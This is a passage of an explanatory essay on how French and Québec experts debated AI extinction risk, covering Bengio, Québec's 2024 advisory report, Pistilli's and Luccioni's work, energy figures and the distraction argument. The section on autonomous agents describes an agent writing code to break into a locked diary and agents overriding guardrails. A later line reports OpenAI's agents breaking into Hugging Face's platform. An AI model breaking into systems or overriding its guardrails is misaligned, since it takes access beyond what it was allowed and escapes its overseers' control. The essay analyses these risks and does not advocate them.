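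### What the government's advisers did with the warning

In April 2023, a month after the open letter, the Québec government asked its innovation council, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, how to govern AI. The council consulted about 250 experts, collected more than 420 responses to a public questionnaire and held a forum for nearly 1,500 people. Obvia's own summary (2024) describes Obvia as having played a key part in the work. The resulting report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024), came out on 5 February 2024. Its first two recommendations are a framework law on AI and an independent authority to apply it.

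The summary opens with experts' warnings and Bengio's call for a pause. Extinction gets one paragraph, the last entry in an annex of risks, after discrimination, privacy, concentrated power and the digital divide. That paragraph says some experts fear a general AI could wipe out or enslave humanity, by accident or deliberately. It adds that AI's environmental damage increases the existential risk.

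In a footnote, they wrongly cite as fact a story that an AI-controlled US military drone turned against its human operator in 2022. The US Air Force had denied in June 2023 that any such test took place, and the officer who told the story had said it was a thought experiment.

The body of the report treats loss of control more seriously. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy propose to regulate AI by use, with strict rules for dangerous uses and none for harmless ones. That doesn't work well for a general model, which has no fixed use, so they suggest that powerful general systems may need separate rules "afin d'éviter une perte de contrôle" (to avoid a loss of control). They explain alignment with the examples of King Midas, who lost his daughter by wishing for gold, and Russell's coffee robot. They also recommend significant public investment in research, including on AI safety. Unlike Villani and the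 French commission of 2024, Québec's advisers gave the danger a modest place in their plans.

They close with a line from an article Bengio co-wrote for TIME in 2023: "nous n'avons pas à choisir" (we do not have to choose) between progress in AI, safety and democratic participation. This contradicts the first premise of the distraction argument, that the two subjects compete. In Québec, a consultation that dealt mainly with work, democracy, culture and the environment followed within weeks of a letter warning about advanced AI. ChatGPT had already drawn governments' attention to AI, so the letter was not the only cause, but it plainly did not displace those subjects. The first official response to the report also concerned current uses of AI. On 29 February 2024, the Gouvernement du Québec (2024) announced an obligation for public bodies in response to the proposal for a public register of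 their AI systems.

### Where Bengio and his critics meet

The panel at Mila in August 2023 brought Bengio together with scholars who doubted parts of his case. The participants then wrote answers to the same seven questions, so readers can compare their answers point by point.

Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at McGill University who chaired Québec's commission on ethics in science and technology, gave the clearest sceptical reply. He regarded the risks of existing systems as major and wanted binding rules urgently, but he saw nothing in recent progress to suggest that an uncontrollable superintelligence was imminent, or even likely. He argued that animal intelligence is the product of long biological evolution and that some of its properties may be impossible without living cells. He added that human thought also involves desires, emotions and a body acting in its surroundings, and that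 one can believe all this without believing in a soul.

Bengio answered that intelligence takes many forms and that a machine's may be quite unlike ours. This is a strong reply, as it was against Ganascia, because Maclure could reassure people only by showing that the particular abilities that make a system dangerous depend on living cells. He acknowledged that theories of this kind remain speculative, though he found some more plausible than others.

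Sonja Solomun, a communication scholar at McGill, gave priority to concentrated power, writing that a handful of companies make decisions that affect billions of people. She also argued that some harms, such as the energy use of large language models, persist even after careful risk assessment, and that society should ban AI where the damage is too great. In response to Bengio on misalignment, she argued that reducing a system's harmful effects would not solve the problem he had described, because the system would still carry political assumptions. The two use "misalignment" differently. Bengio is worried about a machine that does not do what its makers intended, while Solomun is worried about makers whose aims conflict with the public interest.

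Bengio, Québec's most prominent scientist, largely agrees with Delangue about the danger of concentrated power. He made it one of his three main categories of risk, alongside deliberate misuse and loss of control. He doubted that markets would prevent it, since the most advanced AI needs enormous computing budgets and rare skills. He proposed independent audits and non-profit alternatives to the big companies. He also wanted developers to register language models that can program beyond a certain level, keep them off the internet and protect their parameters from copying. Delangue's remedy is to share models openly, which Hugging Face exists to make easy, and Bengio's rules would forbid this for the most capable ones.

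Hugo Loiseau, a political scientist at the Université de Sherbrooke, raised a practical problem with Bengio's international agreements. He wrote that efforts to stop the spread of cyberweapons hardly work because powerful states want to restrain others while staying free to build their own. He still considered the nuclear non-proliferation regime the best available model, a comparison Bengio later made in 2026.

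The distraction argument came from a French guest, Caroline Lequesne, a legal scholar at the Université Côte d'Azur, who warned against "le sacrifice du présent au nom d'un hypothétique futur" (sacrificing the present for a hypothetical future). She accepted that the darkest scenarios were possible, perhaps even probable, but objected to devoting all political effort to them, which Bengio had not asked for. He wanted laws covering every current and anticipated harm, with closer scrutiny for the graver ones. Obvia concluded that the remaining disagreement was about how plausible a loss of control is and how much priority it deserves, and attributed it partly to different ideas of what intelligence is.

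### The six themes in early 2023

Québec readers could also buy Ganascia's book, so a theme missing from local texts may still have been known there. The table covers what people and institutions in Québec had themselves put forward by the time of the open letter.

| Theme | Position in Québec by early 2023 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is science fiction | Not established | Maclure's reply to Bengio dates from August 2023 |
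| Alarm serves the companies that voice it | Not established | Colleret and Gingras (2020) and IRIS (by 2021) questioned promises, not warnings |
| Present harms come first | Established as an agenda, but without a ranking against extinction | Montréal Declaration, 2018 |
| Power is too concentrated and openness is the remedy | Established, with an exception for dangerous algorithms | Montréal Declaration, 2018; Colleret and Gingras on concentration, 2020 |
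| AI's energy use must be restrained | Established, without measurements | Montréal Declaration, 2018 |
| Machines should not be described as persons | Partly established | Montréal Declaration, 2018, on design only |

Québec adopted a principle on AI's energy use in 2018. Stéphane Roche, who leads Obvia's work on digital restraint, developed that principle in June 2026 when he told Dessureault about AI's demand for electricity, water and metals. He added that more efficient systems may encourage so much extra use that the savings disappear, which is known as the rebound effect.

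Of the arguments made in France, the claim about corporate motives was the hardest to apply in Québec, because Bengio, the person most visibly raising the alarm, is a professor who wants governments to restrict the most powerful models and pay for public laboratories. He has interests too, since he asks for more money for safety research and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that does it. But a sceptic making this argument in Québec would have had to explain why he wanted tighter limits on the industry.

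## Giada Pistilli's interviews, essays and talks in French

Before she joined Hugging Face, Giada Pistilli spent two and a half years at Les Petits Bots in Paris, where she led a team studying the ethical design of chatbots for French local governments. She describes herself as bilingual in French.

Pistilli probably reached her largest audiences on television and radio. She names the television channels BFMTV, TF1 and France 24, programmes on the radio station France Culture, and the newspaper *Le Figaro*, but gives no dates or subjects. More detail is available about the occasions below, most of which had smaller audiences.

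| Date | Occasion | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2022 | Seminar at Université Grenoble-Alpes | General AI versus narrow AI | Title |
| 16 December 2022 | Study day at LORIA, a computing laboratory in Nancy | How BigScience governed its language model | Title |
| Late 2022 or 2023 | Polytechnique Insights, an online magazine | Not stated | Contributor page |
| 6 July 2023 | Seminar at a Sorbonne robotics institute | Language models and ethics | Title |
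| 12 November 2023 | Rencontres Michel Serres in Agen | AI characters in video games | Title |
| March 2024 | Profile in the magazine *XXI* | Her career | Published article |
| 24 April 2024 | Hearing at Paris City Hall | AI and ethics | Official record |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI day at Paris City Hall | Relations between people and AI systems | Her own post |
| Early 2025 | Interview with Philonomist | The Chinese company DeepSeek | Her own post |
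| Early 2025 | "En société", on the channel France 5 | The history of AI | Her own post |

The date of the Polytechnique Insights piece is an estimate. The magazine introduced Pistilli as a final-year doctoral student with more than three years in industrial research, which fits late 2022 or 2023.

None of the titles or announcements mention extinction. This is only weak evidence that nobody raised it, since a two-line post would be unlikely to record a question from a presenter or the audience. But it suggests that neither Pistilli nor her hosts considered extinction her subject.

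The April 2024 hearing was municipal, not parliamentary. According to the Ville de Paris's *L'IA et l'éthique* (2024), Pénélope Komitès, the deputy mayor for innovation, ran it as the eighth in a series of hearings with people from the AI sector. Pistilli shared the session with Éric Salobir, president of the Human Technology Foundation. The political groups sent advisers and staff, so the direct audience was small, but these people brief politicians.

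Pistilli lists four signed op-eds, none of them in French. Three appeared in English in Tech Policy Press, and *Wired Italia* published the fourth, on systems like ChatGPT as mirrors of loneliness. In one of the English pieces she applied the distraction argument to AI consciousness, saying that debates about it draw attention away from more urgent issues. Op-ed writers choose their own subjects, but journalists usually choose the subject of an interview, so French audiences mostly heard Pistilli on subjects that other people had picked.

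### Narrow AI instead of general AI

Pistilli's Grenoble seminar, which she gave two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, came closest to the extinction debate. She compared general AI, which could do most of the intellectual work people do, with narrow AI, which is built for one task. In her doctoral thesis, *For an ethics of conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she recommended prioritizing narrow AI because it is more feasible to oversee and control technically.

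Her earlier work shows why this is plausible. If a town wants a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection, its makers can list the questions it should handle, check the answers and name the official responsible for a mistake. But nobody can write such a list for a model that accepts any question. Québec's official advisers ran into the same difficulty in 2024 when they proposed to regulate AI by its use.

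Ganascia argued that a machine superior to people was implausible, while Pistilli argued that general AI was a poor goal whether or not anyone could build it. Her recommendation would have little point if developers had no chance of building a system too general to supervise closely. On this question she was closer to the French campaigners for red lines than to Ganascia or Julia, although her concern was ethical oversight and she did not forecast a catastrophe.

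The recommendation has become harder to follow since she first made it. General language models now outperform many specialised programs at their own tasks, so choosing a narrow program may mean accepting worse translations or code. Companies also make narrow products by instructing a general model to stay on one subject. The rubbish-collection chatbot may well be a general model underneath, and a persistent user can sometimes get it to discuss something else. A town that buys a narrow product may therefore no longer get a system that is easy to control.

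Pistilli's argument that controllability is a reason to prefer narrow systems is still the most distinctive one she is on record as bringing to a French audience, since neither Ganascia nor Alombert had made it. But probably few people have encountered it. She wrote the thesis in English with a French abstract, and its page in the national archive shows 532 downloads. She also sometimes used English for audiences in France. In *Conversational AI Ethics*, she announced a November 2023 keynote in English at École polytechnique on the philosophical foundations of ethics and on open projects such as BigScience.

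### A pony among unicorns

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a language model that performed about as well as the leading American ones, apparently at much lower cost, even though the United States had restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. Pistilli discussed it with Philonomist, a French site on philosophy and business, and called DeepSeek "un poney au pays des licornes" (a pony in the land of unicorns, or start-ups worth more than a billion dollars). She claimed that the chip embargo had forced the company to optimise, which had led to a more frugal AI.

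The first half of that is credible, because engineers who can't buy more computing power have to get more out of what they own. The second half is less certain. DeepSeek's new model reasoned at length before answering, which takes more computation per question than an immediate reply. Cheap models also attract more use, the rebound effect that Roche later described in Québec. A company can therefore save energy in training and still add to overall consumption.

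Pistilli used DeepSeek as a topical example of frugality, a theme Villani had put into French policy in 2018, but her announcement contains no measurement of her own. She also wrote that her colleagues were already preparing to reproduce the model. They could try because DeepSeek had published its parameters, so the example supported openness as well as frugality. The same facts could trouble a reader worried about loss of control, because if a company can nearly match the leaders with fewer good chips, governments can rely less on chip controls to decide who builds powerful systems.

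After her France 5 segment traced the history of AI, Pistilli asked what value people add if AI can surpass them at certain tasks. She took for granted that it can, and worried about human worth and work. Her concern is closer to Besnier's fear of a diminished humanity than to Bengio's fear of losing a conflict.

Pistilli's work overlaps with Alombert's on two other subjects. In an English post from the same winter, Pistilli recalled that when ChatGPT came out, she and some colleagues had already wondered whether it would flatten language and make online content uniform. Alombert published the argument at length in French in February 2025. They could each have reached it independently, but the French-speaking public associates it with Alombert.

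Pistilli also shares Alombert's objection to describing machines as persons. Alombert, like Canguilhem before her, mainly criticised the vocabulary. Pistilli studied the products and argued that an assistant may feel like a companion because of clever design rather than a great technical advance. With two colleagues she developed INTIMA, a benchmark that tests chatbots for companion-like behaviour. Researchers can use it to check whether a designer's changes to a chatbot's behaviour worked, and the philosophers had offered no such test. However, she published the research in English and her magazine piece on loneliness in Italian. A French audience is most likely to have heard any of this at her City Hall talk on relations between people and AI systems.

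### Biases on both sides

In 2025 Pistilli also co-wrote a paper that makes it difficult to count her simply as a sceptic. Palminteri and Pistilli (2025), in *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models*, criticised two extremes. Inflationary claims present language models as a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) or even machine consciousness. Deflationary claims dismiss them as mere tricks with no genuine cognitive abilities. Pistilli and Stefano Palminteri, a cognitive scientist in Paris, suggested that ordinary cognitive biases may produce or worsen both. They named three:

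- **Cognitive dissonance** is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict, which people often relieve by reinterpreting one of them. A linguist who has taught for decades that statistics can't produce good grammar may find it easier to call a fluent chatbot a trick than to rewrite the lectures.
- **Wishful thinking** means believing what one would like to be true. An investor may want AGI to be close, and somebody frightened by talk of catastrophe may want machines to be stupid.
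- **The illusion of depth of understanding** is the mistaken feeling of knowing how something works, which tends to disappear when someone asks for an explanation. It can affect people who confidently say that a model thinks, and equally those who confidently say that it only predicts the next word.

The examples are invented to show how each bias could work. Palminteri and Pistilli recommended a "skeptical open mind", which means studying the models' abilities scientifically while being cautious about exaggerated claims.

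This conclusion is uncomfortable for some participants in the French debate. Arguing that alarm serves the companies that voice it encourages listeners to distrust warnings because of the speaker's motives. Palminteri and Pistilli extended the same suspicion to people who dismiss the technology, and Julia's claim that artificial intelligence doesn't exist is an obvious candidate for it.

Pistilli put it more boldly in a post announcing the paper, where she told readers that "your position likely stems from psychological biases" whether they expected AGI or saw AI as fancy autocomplete. The paper's more cautious "may" is easier to defend. A bias can explain why someone holds a belief without making the belief false, so one camp could be right even if both are biased. Researchers have to test a model to find out whether it can plan a cyberattack.

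No critic seems to have answered the paper point by point. The nearest thing to a reply is *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), in which Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, a group of philosophers and Google researchers, cite the paper's definition of inflationary claims but adopt a broader one. They count any attribution of mental states to a language model as inflationary, and they defend a modest form of such attribution. They start from the example of a pen friend. If someone writes to us coherently for years, we assume a mind is behind the letters unless we find a reason to think otherwise. They think it would be arbitrary to refuse a machine the same starting assumption only because it is a machine, though evidence can overturn it. They are more willing to attribute beliefs and desires, which they think we can understand in undemanding terms, than consciousness.

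They also question the common dismissive argument that a model's silly mistakes show it lacks understanding. Models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they receive text in chunks rather than as separate letters, so the failure resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the man in the story was Noah, and nobody concludes that they can't understand the question.

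If Grzankowski and colleagues are right, a cautious observer should be more willing to attribute simple mental states to models than Palminteri and Pistilli's warning about exaggeration might suggest. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff make a related complaint about people who call models "just" next-token predictors. They ask these critics to specify which essential capacity the models lack and to justify the claim. Asking for this is probably more useful than diagnosing the other side's psychology.

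None of this settles how dangerous the models are, since that depends on what they can do.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Pistilli came closest to the views of people who warn of disaster in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a paper she wrote with three Hugging Face colleagues, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Luccioni. They argued that the risks to people rise as users hand more control to an AI agent, and they adapted earlier work to divide systems into five levels.

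| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces an output that has no effect on the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Chooses which of two or more paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the details to give it | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and when to stop | Which functions exist |
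| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing |

An AI office assistant could pass through all five levels. At the first it summarises emails, at the second it picks out the urgent ones, and at the third it fills in a calendar invitation. At the fourth it keeps checking diaries and writing to colleagues until it has arranged the meeting. At the fifth, if it cannot open a locked diary, it may write a program to get into it.

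To reach their conclusion, Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from products, industry surveys and news articles, and examined how more autonomy would affect fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and truthfulness. Some risks exist at every level because the underlying model is unreliable, and others grow with autonomy because an error in one step carries into the next and fewer people can stop it. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the system can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. A system that writes its own code can open a route they never thought of. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful or efficient, but they found no clear benefit that required full autonomy, and recommended systems that leave people some control.

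As a warning, they cited a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised the error. The example shows why human control can matter, but also how much it depends on having a second source of information to check against. An employee who approves an agent's actions all day without one may soon approve everything.

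The analysis is conceptual, and Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They also define the top level inconsistently. In their table, an agent reaches it by writing and running new code, which ordinary programming assistants now do routinely, so under this definition the proposed ban would remove a good deal of useful software. Elsewhere they describe the top level as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". That makes the ban much easier to accept, but leaves the hard question of whether any constraint will hold.

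The Hugging Face researchers wrote about severe risks to human life, including from agents that operate missile systems, and about agents that might override their guardrails, but they did not predict extinction. They likened the danger to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips no matter whom it harms. The comparison is loose, because they had in mind safe-looking steps that combine into a harmful result, while people who worry about extinction usually use the example to make the same point as Russell's coffee robot. Still, the researchers were treating a standard example from the extinction debate as relevant to products on sale.

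They did so without describing machines as persons. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that AI agents have agency in the philosophical sense, which usually involves beliefs, desires and acting for reasons. They based their case instead on practical autonomy, meaning the ability to act without a person's direct intervention. Ganascia had accused prophets of the singularity of confusing these two ideas. Mitchell and colleagues separated them and still identified a danger, which supports the reply that practical autonomy is enough to cause trouble.

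Both papers came out in English, and French readers seem to have seen little of either. Pistilli announced a follow-up on agents in *MIT Technology Review*, also in English, and the philosophers who cited the bias paper wrote for other academics. Her French posts from those months were about DeepSeek, the history of AI and the day at City Hall. A France 5 viewer could easily have taken her for a straightforward sceptic about disaster, although in the agents paper she asked developers not to build a whole class of systems.

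Pistilli now works on Mistral AI's science team, where she studies how models behave and how well they suit different cultures and languages. She must have moved in early 2026, so she had already left Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its platform that July, a concrete example of the loss of control that people had warned about.

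## Sasha Luccioni's interviews and talks in Québec and France

Sasha Luccioni, one of Pistilli's three co-authors on autonomous agents, studied in both France and Québec. Her *CV* lists a degree in language science from the Sorbonne Nouvelle in Paris, a master's in cognitive science from the École normale supérieure (ENS) and a 2018 doctorate from the Université du Québec à Montréal. She was an AI researcher at Morgan Stanley until 2019 and, according to Trellis, left because she worried about how to explain and justify the technology's emissions and water use. Mila's *La Bourse Antidote 2021 attribuée à Sasha Luccioni* (2021), a French-language press release about a $20,000 fellowship, introduces her as a postdoctoral researcher under Bengio. She joined Hugging Face the same year.

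### Appearances in French and in English

Luccioni's appearances in French have mostly been about energy and climate. In September 2023, Sandusky (2023) presented Luccioni's report on language models on the French site of CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The report offers ways to assess a model's footprint over its whole life, from mining rare metals for the hardware to cooling the data centres. Luccioni said in French that informed decisions about sustainability and efficiency would matter more as companies built these models into everyday tools.

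Two months later the Montréal newspaper *La Presse* featured her with Ravy Por, another AI specialist from Québec. The encyclopedia entry *Sasha Luccioni* gives the headline of Alexandre Sirois's article as "Elles n'ont pas peur de l'IA" (they are not afraid of AI). PrometheusRoot's anonymous profile *Sasha Luccioni* lists two 2025 episodes of the French podcast Trench Tech, one of them a rerun.

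She also spoke in English for French hosts or audiences. In *Paris AI Summit* (2025), an interview on France 24's English channel, she discusses transparency. In *The Butterfly Effect*, a keynote video on Dailymotion, she refers to events of early 2025 and quotes prices in euros, which suggests a European audience.

| Date | Occasion | Language | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2023 | CIFAR's French site | French | Footprint of language models |
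| 26 November 2023 | *La Presse* | French | Not being afraid of AI |
| 2025 | Trench Tech podcast | French | AI and the climate crisis |
| 2025 | Trench Tech podcast, rerun | French | AI's environmental impact |
| 15 September 2024 | AFP interview in Montréal | Published in English | Energy use of generative AI |
| 8 February 2025 | France 24 English | English | Transparency |
| 11 June 2025 | Lecture at the ENS in Paris | English title | Effects on society and the environment |
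| 2025 | Keynote | English | Effects on society and the environment |

The list may be incomplete. It includes nothing from the public broadcaster Radio-Canada or the newspaper *Le Devoir*, but journalists call Luccioni, a Montréal researcher, so often that she may well have spoken to both. AFP also sells its stories in French, so the 2024 interview could have reached French-speaking readers. Luccioni has written opinion pieces in English too, and has a contributor page, *Sasha Luccioni*, at Tech Policy Press, which published three of Pistilli's op-eds.

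The ENS lecture came with a one-year chair on social justice and AI, to which a committee appointed Luccioni in January 2025 after a public call for proposals. The chair directly connects Québec and France through its partners, which are the ENS, the Abeona Foundation, Université Laval and Obvia, according to Obvia's *Dr. Sasha Luccioni appointed Chair, Social Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the French AI commission of 2024, co-founded Abeona and also headed the ENS board. People already close to French AI policy therefore invited Luccioni to address this Paris audience.

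The École normale supérieure's booking page, *The Butterfly Effect*, advertised a 90-minute evening lecture by Luccioni in the rue d'Ulm. She argued that sustainability should include social and economic effects as well as ecological ones, according to the ENS Foundation's *Exploring Ethics and AI*. Neither the title nor the foundation's account mentions extinction.

### The argument of the TED talk

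Luccioni's best-known statement on existential risk is in English. She begins *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*, her TED talk from autumn 2023, with an email from a stranger who told her that her work would end humanity. Her response amounts to this argument:

1. AI already does damage. It uses energy and emits carbon, developers train it on artists' and authors' work without consent, and it can discriminate against people.
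2. People can measure this damage and start reducing it now.
3. Focusing on AI's future existential risks distracts from that work.
4. People should therefore concentrate on the damage AI does today.

She gives good evidence for the first step. Training BLOOM, the open model Hugging Face helped create, used as much energy as 30 homes in a year and emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, which is similar in size, emitted about twenty times as much. Her example of discrimination is Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for carjacking after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect.

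For the second step, Luccioni presents tools. CodeCarbon, which she helped create, runs alongside a program and estimates its electricity use and emissions. Artists can use another tool to search for their work in the datasets behind image generators. With a third, anyone can see how these generators portray different professions. The generators mostly draw lawyers and chief executives as white men. People can measure the damage with these tools, but companies won't necessarily reduce it, because a developer who sees a high emissions figure can ignore it.

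The conclusion also depends on the value judgement in the distraction argument, which Luccioni doesn't state, that present harms deserve more attention than extinction risk. She doesn't argue that extinction is impossible or estimate how likely it is. Her title suggests that she will correct the audience's reasons for fear, but she adds new reasons without arguing against the ones they had. Bengio could accept the first two steps of her argument without changing any of his views.

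Little of this argument is visible in her French appearances. The nearest French equivalent is the *La Presse* headline, which came within weeks of the talk. Luccioni told her TED audience that AI *is* dangerous, but a reader who saw only the headline would conclude that an expert found nothing to fear. The CIFAR page and the podcast titles concern energy and climate, which are part of the argument's first step. French-speaking audiences were thus more likely to hear her evidence of present harm than her claim that existential risk distracts from it.

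### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the third step for their 2025 paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results.

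Participants were randomly assigned to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits. They then answered questions about how much various risks worried them. Because the assignment was random, the headlines are the likely cause of any difference between the groups.

Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias or disinformation. They remained much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. If talk of catastrophe strongly distracted individuals from immediate harms, the effect would probably have shown up with so many participants.

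Participants in the experiments read a few headlines once, while the distraction argument is about months or years of coverage. They reported their worries but did not have to choose between causes with their own time or money. They also lived in English-speaking countries, and a French or Québec public that has heard from different people might react differently.

A defender of Luccioni can accept the results and apply the argument to institutions instead of individuals. A person can worry about two things at once, but a summit has a fixed agenda, and a research funder that pays for another project on runaway AI has less left for one on biased hiring software. A survey of individual worry can't detect that competition. Researchers would have to count hearings, grants and laws before and after a wave of alarm. The Québec government's broad consultation in 2023 is evidence against the argument,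 but it is only one case.

The defender's version is narrower than what Luccioni told her audience. She spoke of a distraction from the work people should be doing, which could mean that individuals are distracted or that institutions are. The evidence now leaves only the institutional reading open. The experiments don't test the unstated premise about which work is worth more.

If people in France and Québec resemble the participants, most of them already worried more about present harms than about extinction. Luccioni would then have been agreeing with her audience, so she would have had little room to change their views, and any change would be hard to find.

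### Thirty times a search engine

Luccioni supplied measurements that earlier French and Québec texts on AI's energy use had lacked. Official French documents that have since cited her work include a study of generative AI by PEReN, a state digital unit, and Usbek & Rica's *Y a-t-il une IA pour sauver la planète ?* (2025), a booklet for a public debate at the Sorbonne. The figure that journalists found most quotable is among the hardest to defend.

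In *AI is 'accelerating the climate crisis,' expert warns* (Leiser, 2024), an AFP interview from Montréal, Luccioni warned that generative AI uses 30 times more energy than a traditional search engine. She was particularly disappointed that people used generative AI to search the internet. TechRadar's *Generative AI's energy demands are "accelerating the climate crisis"* reported her call for "energy sobriety". The phrase is unusual in English but familiar in French, and the French government called its 2022 energy-saving drive *sobriété énergétique*.

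The claim probably rests on measurements in *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), which Luccioni wrote with Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University. They ran 88 AI models on ten tasks and recorded the electricity each used for 1,000 inputs. Sorting 1,000 pieces of text into categories took about 0.002 kilowatt-hours on average. Generating 1,000 texts took 0.047, more than twenty times as much, and generating 1,000 images took 2.9.

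They did not measure any search engine. In May 2024 the BBC attributed a factor of 33 to this research, but for a comparison between a generative system and software built for a single task. AFP's figure of 30 most likely comes from the same comparison, with "traditional search engine" replacing the single-task software. The change matters because a search engine, unlike one small model, consults an index that the company has built in advance and may run several AI models of its own.

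The usual figure for the energy used by one search is 0.3 watt-hours, from a 2009 Google blog post. If the claim is right, each use of generative AI would take thirty times that, or 9 watt-hours. Companies published much lower figures in 2025. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, wrote in June that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. In August, Google gave a figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, including cooling and idle machines.

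| Claim | Watt-hours per use | Multiple of a 2009 search |
|---|---|---|
| AFP interview, September 2024 | 9 (implied) | 30 |
| Common estimate, "ten times a search" | 3 (implied) | 10 |
| OpenAI, June 2025, average query | 0.34 | 1.1 |
| Google, August 2025, median text prompt | 0.24 | 0.8 |

By this measure the claim looks wrong by a factor of about 30, but two points count in Luccioni's favour. First, Google also reported that it had cut the energy used for its median prompt 33-fold in a year, which implies about 7.9 watt-hours in spring 2024, or 26 times the 2009 search figure. The claim may therefore have been roughly right for at least one major company when AFP published it. Second, searches have probably become more efficient too. If a search now takes 0.008 watt-hours, Google's 2025 prompt again uses 30 times as much, but nobody outside Google can check this.

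The company figures also have weaknesses. A median prompt is fairly light, so the figure is a poor guide to requests for a long report or a video. Luccioni complained to *WIRED* magazine that Altman had not explained his number at all. Mistral AI was more open in some ways. In July 2025, it published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model, prepared with the French environment agency Ademe. The assessment put a page-length answer at 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. That can't be converted into watt-hours without knowing how the electricity was produced and how much of the total comes from making the hardware.

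Luccioni herself has since criticised careless comparisons with search. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), she and three colleagues traced the "ten times a search" estimate to an offhand remark about cost by the chairman of Google's parent company, a remark that others had combined with the 2009 figure. BetaKit still repeated the estimate in *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*, a 2026 report on her new firm, citing the International Energy Agency.

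A second "30 times" figure in her work is easy to confuse with the one from AFP. In December 2025, an update of the AI Energy Score, Hugging Face's efficiency rating for models, found that reasoning models used roughly 30 times more energy than models that answer immediately, according to PrometheusRoot. This figure is much better founded than the comparison with search because it compares AI models under the same test. It also shows why a low figure for the median prompt may not last, since the total depends on how many users switch to models that reason at length.

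### Scale and its costs

Luccioni's clearest link to French research is the 2024 paper *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, which she wrote with Gaël Varoquaux and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. The first author is Varoquaux, an Inria researcher who had sat on the French commission earlier that year, so the paper is at least as much a product of French public research as of Hugging Face.

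They reject the assumptions that AI improves because it gets bigger and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They argue that demand for computing grows faster than performance, and that a model's size alone is a poor guide to how well it does a task. They also point to useful work in fields such as health and education that needs no giant model. The race for size, they add, harms the environment, draws research towards some problems and away from others, and leaves decisions to the few companies that can afford it.

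Their case against the second assumption is stronger. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will return within a month usually has its data in tables. Varoquaux and two colleagues had shown in 2022 that methods that can run on an ordinary computer still beat deep learning on many medium-sized tables. The first assumption is harder to dismiss because the most capable general systems still come from companies that spend enormous sums on computing, and many good small models were trained partly on the output of larger ones.

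The argument mainly affects the timing of extinction risk. If companies run short of money or electricity for larger models, any danger from those models should arrive later. But if small models become nearly as capable as large ones, more people will be able to run a dangerous system, and governments will find it harder to track them.

In her Dailymotion keynote, Luccioni presented similar ideas to a general audience. She said IKEA can sell a bed for 200 euros instead of 500 because it makes so many, whereas AI's costs rise as it grows. This comparison confuses the cost of one unit with total use. IKEA's total use of wood doesn't fall as the company grows, even though each bed costs less. Likewise, data centres can use more energy in total while each AI answer uses less, as Google's figures show.

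Luccioni's argument about the Jevons paradox is stronger. The paradox, an extreme form of the rebound effect that Roche later described in Québec, is named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as its engines became more efficient. Luccioni applied the same reasoning to people's time. Drivers who use a navigation app spend less time in traffic, but they may use the time they save to travel or shop more, and researchers who count only the minutes saved will miss any extra emissions.

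Luccioni drew on her own career to link the scale of AI models to concentrated power. As a doctoral student, she could train a model on a laptop and submit the result to a leading conference. Training a leading model now costs tens of millions of dollars, so young researchers depend on companies for money and computing. Her complaint is more specific than Delangue's warning about power in the hands of a few, and openness only partly addresses it, because a student who can download an open model for free may still be unable to train a competing one.

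Luccioni also told the keynote audience about an earlier dispute involving LeCun. A 2024 study had estimated a human writer's carbon emissions by taking the yearly footprint of a person in the United States or India and assigning a share of it to the time needed to write a page. By this estimate, AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less per page. LeCun shared the study on Twitter, and others told Luccioni that it showed her work was worthless. She objected that the model had learned from human writers and that the calculation left out rebound effects and lost jobs. An even simpler objection is that no one's footprint disappears when a machine writes the page, because the writer still eats, heats a home and travels.

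Luccioni concluded that people and machines should not be compared, because a human being is more than the tasks they do. Simondon and Canguilhem would have recognised the idea. As a rule it is too strong, since a town choosing between a translator and translation software has to compare them. The quarrel shows again how little the sceptics have in common. LeCun and Luccioni both play down the risk of extinction, but they disagree about whether AI's energy use is a problem.

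### After Hugging Face

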